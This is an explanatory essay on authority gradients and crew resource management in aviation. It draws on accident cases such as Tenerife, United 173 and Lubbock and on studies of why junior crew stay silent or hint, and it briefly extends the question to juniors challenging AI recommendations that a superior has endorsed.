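# Authority gradients, crew resource management and the challenge to AI recommendations that a superior has endorsed

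## What are an authority gradient and crew resource management?

An authority gradient is the difference in perceived authority between a leader and a subordinate. The term comes from aviation, where it describes the captain's authority relative to the rest of the cockpit crew, but it also applies to hospitals, police forces and armies. Crew resource management (CRM) teaches crews to use all available people, information and equipment, which includes voicing and receiving concerns. Airlines began to develop it around 1980, after several accidents in which someone in the cockpit had at least part of the information needed to prevent the crash.

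The two ideas are linked because an airliner carries a second pilot partly to catch the first pilot's mistakes. In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, a 1984 review, the NASA psychologist Clayton Foushee explained that designers gave cockpits several crew members for redundancy, since any individual will sometimes err. He found that this safeguard had failed in two ways. Some captains had ignored their colleagues' warnings, and some crew members had kept the right information to themselves. A steep authority gradient makes both failures more likely.

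### Steep, flat and inverted gradients

Aviation writers usually credit the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards with coining the phrase "trans-cockpit authority gradient" in the 1970s. The original text is hard to trace. In 2023 a user named Antti asked for help finding it on a pilots' forum, because he had found only later citations and two possible dates, 1975 and 1988. The reference article *Authority Gradients*, last revised in December 2024, covers both a team's established hierarchy and the hierarchy its members perceive. Perceptions matter because a subordinate who believes that objections are unwelcome may stay silent under a captain who would have listened.

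A gradient is steep when the subordinate hardly dares to object. James Albright, a former Air Force pilot who writes on flight safety, says cockpit gradients tend to be steep because the law gives the captain authority and the captain usually has more experience and seniority. He retells a story from Robert Gandt's book *Skygods* about a newly trained Pan American first officer in 1971. The aircraft was on approach, 600 feet above the ground with its wheels still up, when the first officer asked whether the captain wanted the landing gear down. The captain rebuked him, then ordered the gear down. Three days later the chief pilot told the first officer to work the gear on command and otherwise keep quiet if he wanted to keep his job. Later that year the same captain flew a cargo aircraft into the ground short of Guam's airport, killing all four people on board. In that story the airline's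 management upheld the gradient too, so a friendlier captain would have removed only part of it.

An inverted gradient arises when the subordinate dominates and the formal leader gives way. Albright's example is Northwest Airlines Flight 1482 in 1990. Its captain had just returned from a six-year absence to a company and an airport he did not know. He relied on a first officer who was still on probation and had exaggerated his record. The accident happened on the ground and killed a crew member and several passengers.

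A gradient can also be too flat. When two pilots behave as equals, each may assume that the other has done the checking. Albright describes two pilots who both avoided confrontation and voted on every decision. They reached Africa without enough fuel for the next leg because each had left the matter to the other. Psych Safety's *CAP 737*, a summary of the British regulator's human factors handbook, describes a more serious case, the crash of Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas in 1988. According to the handbook, efforts to reduce the gradient had gone too far, and the crew chatted about other things at critical moments. "Sterile cockpit" rules are meant to prevent this kind of distraction by banning talk unrelated to the flight at such times.

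Albright therefore rejects the common advice that a gradient should be flat, and recommends a slight slope in the captain's favour. His evidence is a pilot's experience and selected cases, without measurements. The advocates of a flat gradient whom he quotes also leave final responsibility with the leader. Both sides want everyone to be free to speak and one person to decide, and they differ mainly over how much the crew should defer when time is short.

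### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one flown by KLM and one by Pan American, collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, and 583 people died. Both had diverted there after a bomb exploded at Las Palmas. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both had to taxi along the runway, in drifting low cloud. By a few minutes after five the KLM 747 had turned round at the far end and was ready to take off, while the Pan American 747 was still coming along the runway towards it. PBS's *The Final Eight Minutes* names the KLM crew as Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, First Officer Klaas Meurs and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder.

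The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case study *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* reproduces the cockpit recording. Both subordinates spoke up. Meurs was first, saying, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain answered that he knew, and told him to ask for it. The controller then read out a route clearance, which sets the path to fly after departure but does not permit take-off. The captain opened the throttles while Meurs was still repeating it back. Meurs did not object again, and ended his read-back by telling the tower that they were "now at take-off", which the controller understood to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position.

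The controller's reply, an instruction to stand by, overlapped with a message from the Pan American crew that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit. The KLM crew could hear the next exchange, in which the Pan American crew promised to report when they were clear. Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so Schreuder repeated it. The captain replied emphatically, "Oh, yes." Neither subordinate said any more, and the aircraft collided about thirteen seconds later.

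The official inquiry by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), found that the fundamental cause was the captain's conduct. He took off without clearance and did not stop when he could have learned that the runway was occupied. The contributing factors it listed included his worry about a strict new Dutch limit on duty hours, the changing visibility, overlapping radio transmissions and loose wording on the radio. The FAA quotes the report's one sentence on rank, which suggests that the two men were "perhaps influenced" by the captain's "great prestige", which made so large an error hard to imagine.

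*Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) states that the investigation identified a steep authority gradient as a contributing factor, but the report's conclusions do not list one. That explanation is plausible and fits the transcript, but it remains an interpretation because everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died, and investigators could not ask Meurs or Schreuder why they fell silent.

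### United 173, 1978

The second accident led more directly to a change in training. On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 approached Portland, Oregon, with a landing gear fault. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew worked on the problem and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account as *United Air Lines, Inc. McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon, December 28, 1978* (1979).

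The crew discussed fuel several times. Shortly before 17:52 the captain talked about flying for another fifteen minutes. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the first officer repeated the figure as a question, and the flight engineer said, "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." A check at 17:57 showed 4,000 pounds left. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* gives the NTSB's estimate that the aircraft burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had fuel for about eighteen minutes. In an FAA timeline (2022), the engineer said at 18:09 that the total fuel gauge was "down to one", meaning a thousand pounds, and that one tank was empty. Four minutes later the engines were failing, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 18:15.

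The engineer's "Not enough" was plainer than the hints that popular accounts often describe. But none of these remarks converted the amount of fuel into a time by which the aircraft had to land. The Board gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to his crew's advisories. It named as a contributing factor the failure of the other two either to grasp how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across. This wording leaves open how much deference contributed, because the two may have held back or may not have done the calculation. The Board did address rank in a passage that Foushee quotes, observing that a captain's stature and management style may put "subtle pressure on his crew to conform to his way of thinking".

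The Board then asked the FAA to have airlines train their crews in "flightdeck resource management", especially participative management for captains and assertiveness for other crew members. Training juniors to speak up does little good if their captain has not learned to listen.

### What CRM training contains

NASA researchers had been studying cockpit communication for some years when the agency held a workshop in 1979, where airlines and scientists discussed how to teach it. In an experiment from that year, Foushee recounts, H. P. Ruffell Smith had Boeing 747 crews fly a realistic simulated trip from New York to London. An oil-pressure problem forced them to shut down an engine. They then had to choose where to land while a hydraulic system failed, the weather stayed poor and a member of the cabin crew kept interrupting with requests. The crews' performance varied widely, and most of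 their problems came from poor coordination, with lack of technical knowledge playing a smaller part.

United Airlines started the first comprehensive programme in 1981. Early courses were taught as seminars and, according to Becker and Ayton, aimed to correct copilots who lacked assertiveness and captains who behaved in an authoritarian way. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a 2018 NASA paper, that many courses borrowed their material from business schools and assessed each pilot's personality and leadership style. Pilots did not much like this training. The courses aimed to change attitudes, which instructors could hardly measure and which did not reliably carry over to the flight deck.

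The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a second generation of CRM courses that added stress, decision making and group dynamics, and began to train the whole aircraft crew together. This fits the change of name from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management. Trainers also shifted their focus from attitudes to observable behaviour. Crews now fly complete simulated flights in which instructors assess how they communicate as well as how they handle the aircraft. CRM training became mandatory for all pilots in 1995.

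The current form of the training is based on threat and error management, which Becker and Ayton date to 2005. It assumes that every crew will make mistakes. The crew first tries to avoid known threats, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague, by naming them in the briefing. It then tries to catch the errors that happen anyway and, if one gets through, to return the aircraft to a safe state. Earlier generations of pilots had harmed their careers and their standing with colleagues by admitting mistakes. Shively and colleagues expect crew members to point out errors, including their own, more readily once everyone accepts that errors are inevitable. A junior can then correct the captain without implying that the captain is incompetent.

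The skills that airlines teach today include communicating clearly with superiors as well as subordinates, briefing, taking over work from an overloaded colleague, watching one another for mistakes, and leading. Airlines also teach set forms of words for raising a concern and pressing it further. In one technique, "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot says what they are about to do, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. At Tenerife, the captain would have had to announce the take-off and wait for Meurs to confirm that they had permission. CRM still keeps one person in charge. Becker and Ayton conclude from accident records that it has not prevented poor teamwork.

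### The watch officer, the colonel and the software

CRM has always counted equipment among a crew's resources. In the 1970s that equipment mostly supplied readings, but software can now propose a judgement or an action. Shively and colleagues argue that automation is now advanced enough for crews to treat it as a teammate, and that CRM should expand to cover it. Such a teammate can make a wrong recommendation that a superior then endorses.

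A watch officer, who follows incoming reports during a night shift at a military headquarters, might see that software has identified a vessel off the coast as a hostile missile boat. The colonel has approved the identification. The watch officer doubts that it is a warship because it has moved slowly back and forth for the past hour, as a trawler does. The screen does not show whether the colonel studied the images or just accepted the label.

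The situation involves a machine that recommends, a senior who endorses and a junior who doubts. A machine recommendation is an action or judgement that an automated or AI system proposes and that no human has yet endorsed. The identification is a machine recommendation until the colonel approves it, when it becomes a machine-backed recommendation, one that a senior person has endorsed. The watch officer has to doubt both the colonel and the software, whereas Schreuder, in the KLM cockpit, had to doubt one man. The officer also cannot tell whether the colonel judged the identification independently or simply accepted the software's output.

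Automation bias may affect either officer. A person with this bias relies on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. This leads to commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Neither the Tenerife nor the Portland accident involved a machine recommendation, so any lesson drawn from them for the colonel's headquarters is an inference until someone tests it. Research needs to establish whether a subordinate finds a recommendation harder to question when it comes from an AI system and a senior person has endorsed it. It also needs to establish which of aviation's protocols for raising and escalating a concern still work in that case, especially in military staffs.

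## How often do junior crew members fail to stop a captain's error?

The evidence comes from simulator studies, in which researchers stage the captain's failure, and from reviews of what crews did and said in accidents. The simulator figures vary widely, probably because they depend on whether crews expect the event and have trained for it. The accident figures cover only flights that ended badly, so they cannot give a rate for ordinary flights.

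### When the captain stops responding

The most familiar figure comes from an experiment by Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), which Foushee describes in his review. Captains at a major airline pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on the final approach, in a simulator set to poor weather and visibility. In about 25 per cent of these flights, the first officer did not take control and the simulated aircraft "hit the ground". Foushee does not name the airline, but it was probably United, because *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) credits the same three researchers with pioneering work on incapacitation there.

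Foushee also doesn't say how many crews there were, so it is hard to judge how precise the figure is. If five of 20 crews crashed, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in ten to one in two.

It is also unclear how much of the 25 per cent was due to deference. Foushee presents the result as a sign that first officers are reluctant to question captains or take over from them, but he writes only that they failed to act "for some reason". Some may not have noticed that anything was wrong. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), describes a series of 81 simulated incapacitations. Pilots in that series needed help detecting subtle cases in time and knowing what to do once they had recognised one.

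Rank probably mattered more in a real accident that Foushee recounts, the 1979 crash of an American commuter aircraft. The captain, who apparently became incapacitated, was a vice-president of the airline, and people described him as gruff. The first officer, a recent recruit on probation, did not take over. The captain also had a history of not acknowledging what colleagues said in the cockpit, so his silence may not have seemed unusual.

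A later study found a far lower rate. According to the ICAO chapter, the medical director of a major British airline reported in 1984 on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations that instructors had staged during routine simulator checks. In about 800 of them, nothing else went wrong with the flight. One in 400 of those, or about two in all, ended in a crash, and the second pilot took control in the rest. The chapter acknowledges that these crews could anticipate the test, and it assumes a more pessimistic rate of one in 100 for real incapacitations at critical moments. By 1984, ICAO had also required incapacitation training for two-pilot operations, so both training and expectation may explain the hundredfold gap between the two studies.

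Both experiments involved a captain who had stopped functioning. A first officer who takes over from such a captain does not have to overrule anyone. According to the ICAO chapter, a captain who is "obstinate, while physically able and vocally responsive" is a harder problem, and training has worked less well for mental incapacitation than for physical collapse. In 1990 Besco pointed out that everyone understood a captain's "I've got it", but the industry had no universally accepted procedure for a copilot to take over from a captain. The low British figure is therefore weak evidence about how first officers respond to a captain who is alert, confident and wrong.

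### Unchallenged errors in 37 accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) comes closer to that situation. American airlines operating larger aircraft had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The Board carried out major investigations of 75, and in 37 of those it cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The study covers these 37, including United 173. (One was officially an incident, but the Board had investigated it as thoroughly as the accidents.)

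The Board's staff identified 302 errors in the investigation records. They classed 232 as primary errors, such as mishandling the aircraft or skipping a checklist. The other 70 were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of them and flight engineers six, which leaves ten for captains. In 53 of the 70 cases, the Board had judged the colleague's error to be a cause of the accident, and in another 12 a contributing factor.

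Some kinds of error went unchallenged far more often than others. The last column of this table is worked out from the Board's counts.

| Type of primary error | Number made | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness, such as flying to the wrong target values | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
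| Procedure, such as a missed checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All other types | 43 | 9 | 21% |

Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical decision errors. The typical error was a failure to act, especially a failure to "go around" (break off a landing and climb away for another attempt). Captains failed to go around 16 times, in ten accidents. Of the 28 tactical errors that nobody challenged, 20 were failures to act. The Board's explanation is that a decision, unlike an obvious mistake such as a missed switch, is open to argument, and questioning it may look like an attack on the captain's authority. When a captain carries on, there is also no obvious moment to object, so the first officer may wait, hoping the captain will soon correct the error.

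The shares in the table are approximate. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA about the study, explains that some primary errors went unchallenged but staff had too little evidence to record a second error. When one lapse in monitoring let through several similar errors at nearly the same time, staff linked it to only one of them. The true number of unchallenged errors was therefore higher than 70.

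The records also could not show whether a silent first officer had noticed the captain's error. The NTSB counted the same failure whether the first officer missed the error or saw it and said nothing, although only the second is deference.

The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, with the first officer monitoring. Airline pilots commonly take turns flying, so the captain flies about half the time on ordinary flights. The captain was still flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the Board considered least likely to be skewed towards a flying captain. One possible reason is that a captain who is monitoring can correct a first officer without having to challenge a superior. Another is the workload of flying. In the Ruffell Smith experiment, captains who were flying took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine than captains who were not. The Board drew no conclusion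 from the pattern.

First officers made 54 of the monitoring failures, or 77 per cent, but they were the monitoring pilot in more than 80 per cent of the accidents. These totals therefore do not show that first officers monitor captains any worse than captains monitor first officers.

None of these percentages can be used as a rate for ordinary flights, because a successful challenge usually prevents the accident and so keeps the flight out of the sample. Suppose that 1,000 captains each make a dangerous error. In 960 cases the first officer speaks up and the captain corrects the error. Thirty first officers stay silent, ten speak up without effect, and all 40 of these aircraft crash. Investigators would find a silent first officer in 30 of the 40 accidents, or 75 per cent, although only 3 per cent of all 1,000 first officers stayed silent. The same distortion affects any study that starts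 from accidents. To correct for it, researchers would need to know how often captains make comparable errors on flights that land safely, and how their crews respond.

### What crews said before 172 accidents

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) looked for warnings, whereas the NTSB staff had looked for errors. They collected 372 transcripts from three online databases and kept 172 after excluding duplicates, files they could not retrieve and transcripts that were not in English. The accidents took place between 1962 and 2018, killed 11,001 people and involved airlines from 42 countries. The researchers divided the conversations into turns, each consisting of everything one person says before someone else speaks, and analysed the 14,128 turns that they could attribute to a captain, first officer or flight engineer.

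Their first measure was safety voice, which means speaking up about a perceived hazard to someone of equal or higher rank. The research assistants applied it more broadly, marking every turn in which any crew member, including the captain, pointed out a possible danger or expressed concern. The danger could be weather, smoke or a failing engine as well as a colleague's mistake. Routine checklist calls counted only if they raised a concern.

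The second measure was safety listening, or how the person being warned responds. The assistants read the three turns after each warning and scored the response from −1 to 2.

| Score | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Rejected | Surinam 764: the first officer said they looked high for the runway, and the captain replied, "Now it's okay." |
| 0 | Ignored | Air Canada 621: the first officer said they were low on the glide path, and the conversation moved on. |
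| 1 | Affirmed in words | Tower Air 41: the first officer doubted that they could run up the engines much, and the captain agreed but kept to the plan. |
| 2 | Acted on at once | United 173: the first officer said, "We can't make anything," and the captain told him to declare an emergency. |

Someone voiced a concern in every accident except Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed, and TAM 3054. On average, about 14 per cent of a crew's speaking turns contained a warning, ranging from about 1 to 67 per cent. Two coders agreed reasonably well about what counted as a warning (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the researchers checked this on only two transcripts.

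Most warnings got a favourable response. The average score was 0.89, just below the score for verbal agreement. In 82 accidents the crew listened well every time, while in 33 they repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings. On Kalitta 808 the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed, but the captain was looking for a strobe light that marked the landing area, and the aircraft stalled. On Aeroflot 9981 the co-pilot called for a go-around, but the captain first asked why and agreed too late.

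Other crews crashed even though they listened to the junior pilot. The co-pilot of a US Air Force aircraft remarked that there were a lot of birds, and the captain acknowledged it, but they reacted too slowly and 24 people died. On SAS 751, the first officer reported engine trouble several times and the crew understood the problem, but they could not fix it because the engines had ingested ice from the wings.

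Where listening was poor, crews as a whole gave fewer warnings, and so did their junior members. Noort and colleagues infer that people speak up less after a bad response. But the relationship was weak, accounting for only 4 to 5 per cent of the variation between transcripts. The researchers also compared averages for each flight, so the result does not show that a particular rebuff caused a particular first officer to stay silent.

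They then tested the effect of power distance, the degree to which a group accepts unequal power as normal. They scored each airline by its country of registration, using an index by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Junior crew members voiced fewer concerns at airlines from high-scoring countries. A 50-point rise in the score cut the odds of a warning in a junior's turn by about a third. Captains, by contrast, spoke up more as power distance rose.

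Juniors in high power distance countries spoke up less, but listening did not explain why, and power distance was unrelated to how crews responded to juniors. The researchers had expected captains in these countries to listen badly and their juniors to fall silent as a result. The juniors may have decided how freely to speak before the captain had a chance to respond. A country's power distance score is a rough guide to its crews, since airlines employ foreign pilots and the researchers did not know the nationality of anyone on board.

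Crews voiced fewer concerns after 1981, the year Noort and colleagues used to mark the introduction of CRM, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Crews also listened better after that year, and both changes appeared only where power distance was low. The researchers suggest that a first officer does not need to repeat a warning if the captain responds the first time. CRM may also have prevented some accidents in which crews would have spoken up, which would remove those flights from the sample.

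If this explanation is right, a low share of turns containing a warning could come from a crew that had given up or from one whose captain listened the first time. The date is also a crude measure, because airlines adopted CRM at different times, while aircraft and crew sizes were also changing.

Noort and colleagues' findings that captains received a better hearing than juniors and that listening improved after 1981 need extra caution. The paper reports both as clearly significant, but the printed test values are too small to be significant with the printed sample sizes, so it must contain a misprint. The separate test that found improved listening at low power distance airlines does not have this problem.

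### Why both counts can be right

The NTSB found unchallenged errors in 31 of 37 accidents, while Noort and colleagues found voiced concerns in 170 of 172. These findings are compatible because a crew member can fail to challenge an error in time and still voice a concern later. United 173, which is in both samples, is an example. In a case that matches this flight, the NTSB counted the first officer's failure to voice his fuel concern in time as a failure to challenge. Noort and colleagues counted his statement "We can't make anything" as a warning and gave the captain's response their highest score, although by then the engines were failing and the aircraft could not reach an airport.

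The NTSB's total includes any accident in which at least one error went unchallenged. The other total includes any accident in which anyone, including the captain, mentioned a danger at any point. Many accidents will meet both conditions. The recordings therefore show that crews are not typically silent about danger before an accident, but they do not show that junior members usually challenge the captain's decisive mistake.

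Neither study establishes how many juniors noticed the captain's mistake and kept quiet. The NTSB could not separate errors that first officers missed from errors they noticed and let pass. Noort and colleagues did not count the absence of a warning as silence, because a person who perceives no danger has nothing to report. The accident record does support a distinction between two kinds of failure: either nobody raises the problem in time, or somebody does and the warning changes nothing. The reasons juniors hold back or only hint mainly concern the first kind, while the captain's behaviour directly affects the second.

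More recent work examines how people respond to warnings. In *Safety listening*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Reader and Gillespie, Pandolfo (2025) studied transcripts of flight deck conversations before aviation incidents. Pandolfo compared 45 incidents to classify responses to warnings, then tested a coding system on 150 and found strong agreement between coders. A later analysis of 412 incidents found that listening to a warning helped crews who had lost their grasp of the situation to regain it, and that this recovery made the outcome less severe.

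Listening could plausibly prevent harm because a captain who takes a fuel warning seriously has to compare it with the plan, and the whole crew then works from the same facts. Observed incidents cannot prove this, though, because a problem with an obvious remedy is both easier to act on and less likely to end badly. The thesis's summary reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

These findings apply only by analogy to the watch officer who doubts the colonel. They suggest that a rule requiring the officer to speak up would prevent silence but would not by itself make the colonel look at the images again. The colonel could answer by pointing to the software's label, and the identification would stand.

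## Why do juniors hold back or only hint?

Accident records rarely show why a junior stayed silent, so researchers have also used surveys, experiments and interviews with survivors. Their findings support three explanations. The junior may conclude that the senior knows better. A junior who still disagrees may expect that objecting will do more harm than good. Or the junior may object so mildly that the senior does not recognise a warning. A first officer showed signs of all three in less than a minute near Lubbock, Texas, in 2009.

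### The refused go-around at Lubbock

Both pilots of Empire Airlines Flight 8284, a cargo flight, survived its crash, unlike the KLM crew at Tenerife. The NTSB's *Crash During Approach to Landing* (2011) records what the first officer told investigators.

She was flying a twin-engined ATR 42 towards the runway before dawn in freezing drizzle. She called for the flaps, the wing surfaces that let an aircraft fly slowly, but the left ones extended only partway and the right ones stayed in. The captain began moving the flap handle and checking the circuit breakers behind her seat with a flashlight. Neither pilot watched the airspeed, which fell from about 160 knots to 125, below the 143-knot minimum for flying in ice with the flaps in. The stick shaker then went off, vibrating the controls to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall.

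Company policy was to go around after a stall warning, and the first officer knew it. Ten seconds after the warning began she asked, "Should I go around?" The captain said no and told her to continue the descent. He soon took the controls himself and kept descending despite another stall warning and an automatic warning to pull up. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground 47 seconds after her question, seriously injuring him and slightly injuring her.

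She told investigators that asking was her way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". Once the captain had refused, she felt he had a good reason and trusted him to make the right decisions. After he took over, she was still worried and felt she should have called for a go-around again, but did not know why she had said nothing.

She had some reason to trust him. He had 13,935 flying hours to her 2,109, he had long experience of icing while she had very little, and colleagues called him a "guru". But she had been flying while he was looking at circuit breakers. He told investigators he was surprised to find her flying by hand, because he had not heard the autopilot disconnect. He knew more than she did about ice but, at that moment, probably less about what the aircraft was doing, so his "no" was weaker evidence than she thought. He said afterwards that he had been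 worried about the flaps and the ice and had wanted to land as soon as possible. The NTSB concluded that a go-around would probably have prevented the accident.

At the start of their trip, the captain had asked her to tell him if she saw him do anything wrong, and she said she would feel comfortable speaking up to him. The Board still considered the authority gradient steep because of the gap in their experience. It blamed her failure to press the point on that gradient and on minimal training in assertiveness, and thought the captain's quick dismissal had probably discouraged her further.

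An article by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation compares the accident with the 1996 crash of a Continental Airlines DC-9 in Houston. In both cases, the captain rejected a go-around request and the first officer did not challenge him.

### Rank as a sign of competence

Status characteristics theory may explain the first officer's trust. It predicts that group members who recognise a difference in status treat it as a guide to ability, even at unrelated tasks. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues tested this for cockpit rank in 1998. According to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a summary of their paper, they gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot". The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability.

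The students also rated the pilot higher on teaching ability, which the researchers had included because it was unrelated to the job. A captain's rank is some evidence of flying skill but much weaker evidence of teaching ability, so the students inferred more from the label than it justified. However, they judged people on paper and did not have to obey or contradict anyone, so the experiment shows that rank raises perceived competence but not how often this keeps a first officer quiet.

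Milanovich and colleagues argue that deference is a response to the situation rather than a result of personality. Their evidence is that a first officer who defers to a captain will be assertive towards someone lower in the hierarchy. Lubbock fits this view. Captains who had flown with the first officer said she did not seem to have a problem speaking up, although she asked many questions about things she already knew how to do.

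The NTSB report cites a review by Alkov and colleagues (1992) of US Navy mishaps between 1980 and 1990. It found that crews whose members differed by at least one rank made 21 per cent more errors than crews of equal rank. Mixed-rank crews may also have included less experienced members, so rank may not explain the difference.

Rank doesn't explain every missed challenge either. A research review reported by the Flight Safety Foundation distinguishes the effects of each pilot's workload, relative expertise and relative status on a crew. One 2010 study in that review found captains and first officers equally unlikely to challenge a colleague's errors. If deference were the main obstacle, captains should have challenged more often than first officers.

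### What an objection costs

A junior can be fairly sure that the captain is wrong and still say nothing. In a survey of 249 British airline pilots, reported in a 1983 paper by Wheale and cited by the NTSB, nearly 40 per cent of first officers said they had more than once failed to pass on a safety concern. Their reasons included wanting to avoid conflict, which is a concern about the consequences of speaking, and deferring to the captain's experience and authority. Deference to experience also involves a judgement about who is likely to be right.

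*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers reported the most silence. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study lists the main reasons as fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. Pursers lead the cabin crew, so neither group was the most junior on board. Working directly under the captain may discourage people from speaking up more than low rank does, but the survey cannot confirm this.

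Surveys like this probably understate how often juniors defer because they believe the superior is right. A first officer who worried briefly and then decided that the captain must be right may not remember it as a time they kept silent. Those who do remember keeping silent are more likely to have stayed worried, and they can name what they were afraid of.

Hospital research allows a more direct comparison, because it covers different problems with the same kind of senior. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review by Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026), reports that 71 per cent of trainee doctors said they would raise a safety threat with an attending, the senior physician in charge, but only 20 per cent said they would raise unprofessional behaviour. Trainees don't need an attending's medical knowledge to recognise an insult, so the low figure probably has more to do with the risk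 of speaking up than with doubt about what happened. Trainees may also see less to gain, since a rude remark rarely harms the patient straight away. Jabaley and colleagues conclude that trainees consider both whether speaking up is safe and whether it is likely to work. What trainees do on a ward may differ from what they say they would do.

The senior's behaviour affects whether juniors speak up. In one analysis in the review, junior clinicians went quiet after a reprimand. On intensive care rounds, the attending's inclusiveness was the best predictor of whether staff felt safe to speak, and the staff's profession made no significant difference. Noort and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind in cockpit recordings, so the effect of a bad response may be smaller in aviation or harder to see in a transcript.

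A simple inequality shows how belief and cost combine. A junior speaks up if

*q × h × B > C*

where *q* is the junior's estimate of the chance that the danger is real, *h* is the chance that the senior will act on the warning, *B* is the harm that acting would prevent, and *C* is the personal cost of speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 100 and *C* is 5. A first officer who puts both *q* and *h* at one half expects a benefit of 25 and speaks. The captain says no. The first officer now thinks that the danger is less likely, with *q* at 0.2, and that a second attempt would probably fail, with *h* at 0.1. The expected benefit drops to 2 and the first officer stops, although objecting has become no more costly. Pilots do not work this out on an approach, but it shows how one refusal can silence someone who was never afraid of the captain.

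### Warnings that sound like questions

Many juniors use mitigated speech, softening a warning into a hint or question out of deference, instead of objecting openly or staying silent. A well-known example is Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed in January 1982 just after taking off from Washington National Airport. During the take-off run, the first officer noticed that the engine readings were wrong. According to Psych Safety's summary of the Milanovich paper, he warned the captain repeatedly but hedged heavily, as in "that don't seem right, does it?", and no one acted on his warnings. With these words he neither named the reading nor asked the captain to stop, and ending on a question made it easy for the captain to reply that all was well.

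The linguists Joseph Goguen and Charlotte Linde studied this habit with Miles Murphy of NASA in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986). They divided the transcripts of eight accidents into 1,725 speech acts, such as requests, reports and acknowledgements, and coded each for how indirect or tentative it was. They used two transcripts, including United 173's, to form their hypotheses and the other six, including Air Florida 90's, to test them. Subordinates softened their speech more than superiors did. Softening also contributed when crew members failed to open a new topic or to get the captain to accept a suggestion.

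Everyone spoke more directly once the crew knew they had a problem or an emergency. This should help, but only when the crew agrees that something is wrong. A first officer who is still trying to convince the captain that there is a problem speaks as indirectly as in normal flight.

Indirect speech often works well. Goguen and colleagues give an example from United 173, in which the captain said, "What I need is the wind, really." The crew would have understood this statement of a need as an instruction to give him the wind. A captain can rely on such phrasing more easily than a junior can, because juniors have reason to work out what the captain wants. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) point out that captains' requests place a stronger obligation on first officers than first officers' requests place on captains. A captain is therefore freer to treat a first officer's hint as a passing remark.

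In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer gave the same eight written scenarios to 69 captains and 88 first officers from three large American airlines to compare the two ranks. In one scenario, the pilot flying holds course towards heavy rain that the weather radar shows 25 miles ahead. Participants were given the goal of keeping the aircraft out of the storm and wrote down, word for word, what they would say to the other pilot. Fischer sorted their requests into six types.

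| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains gave commands more often than first officers did, and first officers hinted more often. In a related report, *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer reports that commands made up 36 per cent of captains' requests and 10 per cent of first officers'. Alerts and reminders that left the action unstated made up 11 per cent of captains' requests and 27 per cent of first officers'. The scenario supplied the goal, so doubt about what needed to happen cannot explain the first officers' hints.

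When first officers proposed to do something themselves, such as asking air traffic control for a new route, they sought the captain's agreement in 57 per cent of their statements. Captains hardly ever asked for agreement. The pilot who asked "Should I go around?" at Lubbock was also seeking agreement, even though she already had her hands on the controls.

Captains and first officers both became more direct as the risk rose, but American first officers still hinted more often than they used any other approach, even in high-risk scenarios. In those scenarios, they were also less direct about errors that would greatly embarrass the captain than about less embarrassing ones. First officers may therefore give some of their vaguest warnings about a captain's most serious mistakes.

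The pattern varies, though. When Fischer repeated the study with 376 pilots from three European countries, the gap between the ranks was smaller, and one group of first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. A comparison of 28 American women pilots with similarly experienced men found that rank mattered more than gender.

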